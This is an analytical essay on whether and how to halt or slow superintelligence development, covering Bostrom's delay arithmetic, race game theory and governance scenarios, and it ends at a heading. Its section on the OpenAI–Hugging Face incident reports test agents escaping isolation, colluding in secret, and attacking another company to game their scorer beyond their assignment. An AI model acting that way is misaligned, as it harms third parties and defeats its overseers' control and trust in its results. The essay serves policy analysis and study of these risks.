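# Stopping, slowing or regulating the development of superintelligence: the options and what each would cost

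## The danger, and the range of responses to it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Many people who expect them to succeed also expect danger, up to and including human extinction, but disagree about the remedy. Some would let development continue under safety rules. Others would slow the leading companies down, and still others would have governments ban the work everywhere and use force against any project that defied the ban.

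Transformative AI, a weaker notion, is any AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it is superintelligent. A system that automated most office work might qualify even if it were worse at physics than the best physicists.

The central fear is loss of control, meaning that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat this as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that moved towards policy in 2023 and 2024 from technical alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They also worry about misuse (such as a terrorist group with an AI-designed pathogen), war between great powers, and "lock-in", in which a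 harmful order such as a worldwide dictatorship becomes permanent. A measure that lowers one of these risks can raise another, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP), which is enormous for the most capable models. Many proposals for restraint start with the chips because they come from a narrow supply chain and inspectors can in principle count them.

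Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress speeds itself up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and by that standard it had not happened. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) applies it to a process that is already starting. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so the difference is more in wording than in fact. The looser sense is more useful here because the speed-up is gradual.

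All the proposals assume that making each new level of AI safe takes time, and that development may not leave enough of it. Developers have to learn how a new kind of system behaves, work out how to correct its faults, and test the correction, all before the next system arrives. AI can do some of this work, perhaps eventually most of it, but the work will still take time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, argued in a 2026 essay that opponents of restraint often fail to face this. If they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, and they still reject slowing down, he wrote, then their plan for those scenarios is to die. The argument is a good one, but it does not settle how likely the scenarios are or whether any available form of slowing down would work, and Carlsmith concedes that both are uncertain.

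### Safety, foresight and restraint

Carlsmith's earlier essay in the same series, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), sets out three factors that a civilisation needs. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

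In a simple model, every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which runs up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and restraint keeps the frontier from passing that point. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave whose walls are covered in toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and they need the discipline to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime (restraint).

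AI development usually involves several developers, and one developer's caution doesn't protect anyone from another's haste. This is why most of the debate is about restraint. Safety progress also has doubters. In early 2024, MIRI reported that its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds.

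As Carlsmith says, the model leaves things out. Capability does not lie on a single scale, because a system can be superb at predicting protein structures and have no ability to act on its own. Some proposals depend on these abilities being separable.

### How much stops, and who does the stopping

Most of the proposals can be sorted by how much development they would stop. The mildest would let all development continue, provided that developers meet safety standards as they go. Pacing would limit how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. A selective ban would forbid systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, but allow narrower tools. A halt would stop all development beyond a set level of capability or scale, either for a fixed term or until somebody can show that it is safe to continue.

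Proposals for a halt differ in what they would still allow. The strictest would stop practically everything, including experiments on advanced AI that alignment researchers might want to run. Carlsmith prefers a series of gates to one long pause. Developers would have to meet a standard at each new level before moving on, and the regime would include a working procedure for granting permission. Part of the reason is that Carlsmith doubts the world could sustain a total stop for several decades, and so thinks any time gained should go into research on real systems.

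Responses also differ in who enforces the limit. A company can restrain itself. If it is ahead, it can "burn a lead", Carlsmith's phrase for using its advantage to do safety work, but this gives it only as much time as it was ahead. It can also drop out of the race, but whoever stays in still poses the danger. A government can bind all the companies on its territory at once. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable for governments to require of AI companies what they require of nuclear power or commercial flight, a detailed safety case that a neutral third party must accept before work proceeds. National law does not bind rivals abroad. Limiting them would require a group of states to agree on limits and inspect one another, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, or one dominant power to impose limits on everyone else.

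A single company that halts entirely gives the world very little protection, but a worldwide halt needs an enforcer with worldwide reach. Such an enforcer is itself a danger because it concentrates power, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint.

Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, states build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and later use them to impose a worldwide moratorium. It lasts until the field has good grounds to think it can resume without catastrophe, possibly after decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development everywhere. Light-Touch is roughly the world of 2025, with private companies building AI and governments intervening little. In Threat of Sabotage, progress is slow because states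 threaten to wreck one another's projects, which is close to the deterrence proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. The ratings are their own judgements, and they measured nothing to arrive at them.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
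| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Much of this comparison depends on the belief that nobody will soon know how to align a superintelligence. Someone more hopeful about alignment would lower the "high" rating for loss of control under the US National Project and Light-Touch, which would remove much of the Halt's advantage, though not its advantage on war. The comparison also favors the Halt a little, because its low ratings seem to assume that states have already agreed to a halt and kept to it. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving this separately, among the drawbacks, where they also admit that a halt is "not a complete strategy" and would delay AI's benefits.

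### From the 2023 letter to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Contrary Research reported more than 1,000 signatories that month, including Elon Musk, but the laboratories continued training.

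Amodei thought a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. Amodei said that studying them to learn about the alignment of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious objection to the timing of the 2023 letter, but it no longer applies once models can do the things that worry people.

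By 2025 Barnett and Scher were asking for a standing capacity to halt AI development whenever states decide to, rather than a six-month stop. AI companies then began to support versions of this idea. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would be better off if it could slow or pause the most advanced AI work, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026) reported, and in September Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company.

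### AI that does AI research

Most of the evidence on AI's role in AI research comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

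Its experiments are more informative. In one, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run faster without breaking it. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. In another, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in alignment. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

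AI now carries out research that somebody else has defined, and people still mostly decide what is worth doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for each workday of human labour. Agents did very little high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

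The share of work that AI directs is rising quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outside check is important.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to a summary by Scripps News (2026) in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found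 most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. Doubling is far less than one might infer from the code counts, but it is still large. At twice the speed, capabilities that alignment researchers expected in two years would arrive in one.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, taking actions on computers without step-by-step instructions, and OpenAI had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. Over several days the agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside investigators work on its premises for six days, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

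OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack. Because of an error in the test, many had impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some agents noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's scorer lacked the check they were trying to get past.

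The damage was small. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and that OpenAI's customers' data was unaffected. But one of the company's teams had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, and the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observation was. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. In Carlsmith's terms, OpenAI failed at risk evaluation before its restraint could be tested.

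The agents were cheating on a test, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they were trying to gain power. METR's inquiry also concentrated on a single week, and it used AI tools that METR describes as often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. But OpenAI had built the isolation that failed, and the agents cooperated on a scale that nobody had planned. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Amodei went further, arguing that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. Amodei heads Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at his own company.

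OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release. In August it further restricted Astra, its next model, because of Astra's possible hacking ability. OpenAI published what happened to its compute the following week. In the training workloads it analysed, the share going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but total use hardly changed because other models took up about 85% of the freed compute.

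## What delay buys and what it costs

Delaying superintelligence gives people more time to make it safe. Meanwhile, people keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and the world stays exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that it might help prevent. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk from AI falls and how much other harm builds up in the meantime.

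The most detailed attempt to quantify this tradeoff is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but without it will die later from the disease. The analysis is "person-affecting", meaning that it counts only the interests of people alive today. It also treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single launch that either kills everyone or succeeds.

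### Now or never

The crudest comparison is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Suppose that without it the average living person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Suppose also that a successful launch would end ageing, so that everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a person could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97%.

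The general version allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate m, a person can expect 1/m more years. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀, launching now is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, and launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

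The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

Comparing averages can also obscure how risky a gamble is. A 1-in-30 chance of living 1,400 years gives a higher average than a certain 40 years, but few people would take that gamble with their own lives. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told one critic that he never meant the 97% as an acceptable risk, only as the level of risk below which life expectancy goes up.

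Other commenters there objected that a launch could end in more than two ways. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, and ordinary people might not get the life-extending treatments. Bostrom notes an omission whose correction favors launching. A misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

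### When another year is worth waiting for

In practice the choice is about timing. Suppose that a year of life is equally good before and after the launch, and let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. Waiting a year makes the launch safer by however much P falls, and each percentage point is worth 14 years of expected life (1% of 1,400). It also guarantees a little more ordinary life before the gamble. The cost is the chance m₀ of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. Waiting is worthwhile if

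(yearly fall in P) / m₁ + 1 > m₀ × (1 − P) / m₁,

and multiplying through by m₁ gives a simple rule:

yearly fall in P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁.

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5%, and 1,400 years to an m₁ of 0.07%. If P is 20%, the right-hand side is 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or about 1.9%. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it would lower the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points, to roughly 18% or less.

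Bostrom's Appendix A arrives at the same rule by calculus. There, safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, so that P shrinks at a continuous rate r. The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁.

The first term counts the years before the launch and the second the years after it. E(t) rises for exactly as long as the waiting rule holds. Since P falls by about r × P a year, waiting stops being worthwhile when P reaches

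P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and P* is 18.6%. The risk takes eight months to fall to that level if it starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. Both times match Bostrom's published results. The stopping point, P*, depends only on death rates and the speed of safety work, not on the starting risk.

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for decisions about the next few years. He also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. He gets 2.5% by assuming that people face the same risk of death at every age, but most people die old. A successful launch would give every survivor the same 1,400 years, so the loss from a short delay is the share of people who actually die during it.

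With an annual death rate of 0.75% and P still at 20%, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.5 percentage points, and the best delay in the example above grows from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. Still, in this case the choice of death rate matters more than discounting, quality of life or risk aversion, which the paper discusses at much greater length.

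### How long the delays are

The table gives Bostrom's best delays for a range of starting risks and rates of safety progress, with the 2.5% death rate.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
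| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year the paper prints 14.3 years. A commenter who rebuilt the table found the slip, and the formula does give 31.4.)

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and safety work lowers it slowly but steadily. If safety work goes very fast, a short delay is enough. If it makes no progress, people die during the wait and the risk stays the same, so the best choice is to launch now or, if the risk is 99%, never.

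Bostrom then adds three cumulative complications. First, he discounts the value of a year of life by 3% for each year it lies in the future. Next, he assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life before it. Finally, he gives extra years diminishing value, so that the tenth century of a life is worth less than the first, by an amount he takes from health economics research.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
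|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now | 27.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that success would bring much more than the value of the near years that failure would destroy. In the waiting rule, it lowers the required fall by 3% × P, so at a P of 20% the required fall drops from 1.9 points to 1.3. If life would be better after the launch, the wait shortens, because people spend each year of waiting in the worse life.

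The model's results are least stable when the risk is high and safety work is slow. With a 50% risk falling by 1% a year, the best delay jumps between zero and 29 years as the assumptions change. Many of the people who most want a halt believe the world is in roughly this position, so the model is of little use to them in deciding how long to delay.

Even the best launch date can be very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, a planner who starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and cuts that risk by a tenth each year still faces a 20.6% chance at launch.

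The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy teenager has time to wait. Bostrom argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to have less time left. Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken that argument. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years with fewer deaths than ten years would bring at today's rates. Some commenters complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a fair complaint given how much depends on that likelihood. Bostrom answers that longevity research has been slow so far.

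### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work probably progresses faster at some stages than at others. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have a system capable enough to launch, they can test it directly, try corrections on it and use its own abilities to help. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next twelve, then 5% or 10% a year, and finally 2% a year.

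If such a system is still five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best pause after it arrives works out to 1.3 years. If the planner can also speed up development, the best policy, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip the five years, reach the windfall immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

Another version of the model adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The planner launches once the system has passed enough tests, rather than on a date fixed in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years because good results make further waiting unnecessary. Testing has no benefit if decision-makers ignore the results.

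The advice to hurry depends on the size of the windfall, which Bostrom assumed. It also depends on all of the AI risk coming at launch, so that a finished but unreleased system can do no harm. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an internal test, before any release. If a system can escape while its makers are still studying it, the time between completion and launch is dangerous too, and reaching that stage sooner with less preparation is a worse idea than it is in the model.

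Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### The case for waiting longer

Carlsmith does a parallel calculation for civilisation as a whole, in which the harm from delay is background existential risk rather than individual deaths. This is the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. For living people, the threshold was 1.9 points using Bostrom's figures and 0.5 using the actual death rate.

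*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) describes the same kind of trade-off. If a successful launch would eliminate a yearly background risk b, waiting is worthwhile as long as P falls each year by more than b × (1 − P). Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. With b at 0.1%, the best delay is about 29 years, and the launch goes ahead once the risk is just under 1%. If safety work removed only 2% of the remaining risk a year, the launch would go ahead at a risk of nearly 5%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

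The essay *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a rougher test, under which delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others. This test leaves out how fast safety work progresses. A very large AI risk that never falls is no reason to launch later rather than sooner, though it may be a good reason never to launch.

Ethicists have long disagreed about how much weight future generations deserve, but even a little weight changes the result. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait rose from eight months to 11 years. These people's remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch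 fell from 19% to about 6%. Launching immediately was no longer optimal in any case in Bostrom's basic table.

This supports the main complaint of Bostrom's critics. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the focus on living people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish reckless-looking conclusions and then disown them as the output of one moral view. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, pointed out that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, added that living people also want things the model doesn't count, such as good lives for their children and the survival of the world.

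Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is one part of a fuller ethics and worth working out separately, even for people who don't accept it as the whole. Love for one's family also gives both sides an argument, since people have parents as well as children. Bostrom also argued that governments behave much more as if they cared about current citizens than about all the people who might ever live, because they spend far more on present comforts than on preventing climate change. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and the 10% test shows how much the difference matters.

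Häggström also objects that people have not consented to the risk, and this objection holds whatever numbers are used. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström thinks a solid majority should agree before anyone takes such a risk on everyone's behalf. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that one can analyse a trade-off without saying who should make the choice. That is true, but a developer who launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone. A government that imposes a long delay also decides for dying people who might have preferred the gamble, although its decision can be reversed.

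### When more safety costs more than it saves

The same arithmetic counts against the demand that superintelligence be almost certainly safe before anyone builds it. Suppose the risk has come down to 1% and safety work still removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Getting to 0.1% would take another 22 years and lower AI risk by 0.9 percentage points, but a background risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 2.2% over those years. Humanity's overall chance of survival would fall, and at the present rate more than 1.3 billion people would die of ordinary causes during the wait.

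The conclusion depends on the background risk, which nobody can measure. If that risk were 0.01% a year, waiting the extra 22 years would be worthwhile for civilisation, though still not for most people now alive. The conclusion also assumes that superintelligence would remove the other dangers, and that somebody could tell a 1% risk from a 10% one. OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing in July, so a developer's estimate of 1% deserves little trust. The real risk is likely to be higher than the stated one, so a regulator might reasonably require a stated risk close to zero. This margin for error should shrink as measurement improves.

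### What the time is for

All these calculations assume the speed of safety work is fixed, but it depends on what researchers can do during the delay. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would deprive alignment researchers of the good models they need. Researchers make progress by trying a method on a real system, seeing how it fails and trying again. If they may only use old models, they run out of things to learn. In terms of the waiting rule, the pause itself would then reduce the yearly fall in P, perhaps to less than the loss from waiting another year.

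Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter was similar, but by 2026 he thought the available models made extra time useful. These models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and the July incident alone gave investigators more than a thousand long transcripts. AI can also do some of the research, as it did in Anthropic's supervision experiment. If that help proves reliable, researchers could do more safety work in a year of delay than they could have in 2023, even if capabilities didn't advance during that year.

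Belrose's argument against a pause is therefore weaker today than in 2023, but it still matters for how to design one. A rule that stops the training of more powerful models but lets researchers experiment on existing ones would keep most of the benefit, whereas closing the laboratories would lose it. Bostrom's windfall is also a reason to delay in stages, as Carlsmith's series of gates would, because each new level of capability gives researchers something new to examine.

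Yudkowsky and Soares do not think more work can make current methods safe. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Bostrom summarises it, they regard disaster as almost certain and want an indefinite global ban. They would use the time for human enhancement, which they already favoured in 2024, and they seem to want superintelligence eventually, with genetically engineered researchers guiding the transition. On this view, most of what companies now call safety research would barely reduce the risk.

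The waiting rule handles this case badly because it is based only on the coming year. Suppose the risk is 95% and stays there for 30 years, until enhanced researchers bring it down to 5%. Because the risk does not fall in the early years, people following the rule would launch immediately, with an expected 70 years of life each. If they waited 30 years, they could expect about 650, even at Bostrom's high death rate and with no weight on future generations. But if the risk today were 20% and the same wait reduced it to 1%, launching now would give them 1,120 years and waiting about 675. For people who count only the living, the case for a delay of decades depends on a very high estimate of the present danger and on confidence that the enhancement programme would work.

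## Why rivals race, and when they would slow down together

A developer that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so many people who accept the danger still think restraint is hopeless. Whether they are right depends partly on which of two simple games from game theory the race resembles.

In the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. A classic arms race works the same way, and the rivals can't avoid the worse outcome without an enforceable agreement.

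In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes hungry. Each hunter does best by doing what the other does, so they can keep cooperating without enforcement if each expects the other to cooperate.

Carlsmith argues that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often assume it is, because whoever builds a superintelligence that kills everyone dies too.

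### A worked example

Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries, A and B. A believes the risk of extinction is 50% if A builds superintelligence first, 60% if B does, and 10% if neither rushes. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how good the surviving worlds would be, so the scores here are illustrative. A scores its own preferred world order at 1, B's at 0.5, a shared order at 0.75, and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to be first.

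If A rushes alone, it has a 50% chance of a world worth 1, an expected value of 0.5. If only B rushes, A has a 40% chance of a world worth 0.5, an expected value of 0.2. If both rush, A's expected value is the average of those two, 0.35. If both hold back, A has a 90% chance of a world worth 0.75, an expected value of 0.675.

| Expected score for A | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
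| A rushes | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A should hold back if B holds back, and rush if B rushes. Suppose B reasons the same way and thinks its own project is the safer one. (They can't both be right about that, but each acts on its own belief.) Then there are two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both rush. In either case, neither country gains by changing course alone.

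If p is the chance that B holds back, A does better by holding back when

0.675p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.35(1 − p),

which means p must be above about 46%. If A thinks the chance is only 40%, it will rush, and B will then have good reason to rush as well. Carlsmith warns that pessimism about a rival can fulfil itself in this way, and that credible signs of willingness to slow down can make cooperation more likely.

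The result depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If mutual restraint left a 30% risk of extinction instead of 10%, A would have to be 86% confident that B would hold back too. If it left a risk of more than a third, A would do better by rushing whatever B did. Both might still prefer a mutual slowdown to a race, so the game would then be a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers who find better ways to use a delay therefore also make it easier for rivals to agree on one.

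Restraint becomes easier if the safety of both systems matters, not just that of the first to arrive, as assumed so far. If both countries rush, both may finish, and humanity may need both systems to be safe. If the two projects fail independently of each other, the chance that both are safe is 50% × 40%, or 20%, and A's expected score falls to 0.15. A's expected score is 0.2 if it holds back while B rushes, so A should hold back whether or not B rushes. Carlsmith mentions this possibility, though two projects that use similar methods would probably share many faults.

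Carlsmith's analysis draws on *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which starts from an ordinary arms race between two players. A player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then adds a chance that if either player builds, everyone is destroyed and each player loses ten units. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45%. From 45% to 90%, each player should copy the other, and above 90% neither should build. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean little. But it follows that rivals who came to see AI as more dangerous could find it easier to stop, even if they trusted each other no more than before.

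Grace also points out that countries have held back from some valuable technologies without any treaty. Few have pursued the genetic modification of humans, although it might make them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. This is only partly encouraging, because gene editing never offered a government or company an advantage as large or as quick as the one many people expect from AI.

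### When one side denies the danger

The example changes if B thinks the risk of extinction is zero. With the same scores, B expects 1 from rushing alone and 0.75 from holding back together. If A rushes, B expects 0.75 from rushing too and 0.5 from holding back. B therefore gains 0.25 by rushing, whatever A does, and expects the same 0.75 from a mutual slowdown as from a mutual race. A can't change B's choice by promising to hold back, and since A knows that B will rush, A will rush as well.

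Carlsmith says that such a player makes the situation worse than a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because it would not want the agreement. Evidence of the danger might change its mind. Carlsmith notes that a country unconvinced by the danger of misaligned AI could also want limits to stop a rival from achieving military supremacy. If B expected to lose the race three times out of four, a mutual race would be worth only 0.625 to it, and it would prefer a mutual slowdown. But B would still be tempted to cheat, so A would want to inspect its projects.

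### Slowing down alone

A developer can also slow down without waiting for an agreement. This requires no international authority, so there is less danger of concentrating power. But a developer that uses its lead for safety work has only until its rivals catch up, and if several companies race to gain such a lead, perhaps none will get far ahead.

Dropping out means slowing down even if that leaves the developer behind. A developer might do this because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. It might also hope to ease the pressure on others, or want to act as it would like everyone in its position to act. It can put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away.

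In the worked example, if B rushes, dropping out lowers A's expected score from 0.35 to 0.2. To make up the difference, A's published safety research would have to cut the risk from B's project from 60% to below 30%, which is a large reduction to expect from research that B might ignore.

Grace describes a case in which the cautious side does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero. In this case, a misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities but gets half the benefit of the cautious side's safety work. This makes the rival's victory fairly safe, which is better for the cautious side than an unsafe victory of its own. Grace calls these models flawed and very sensitive to their inputs. The result here depends on the rival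 using the safety research, which a rival that denies the danger may not do.

### How long is the American lead?

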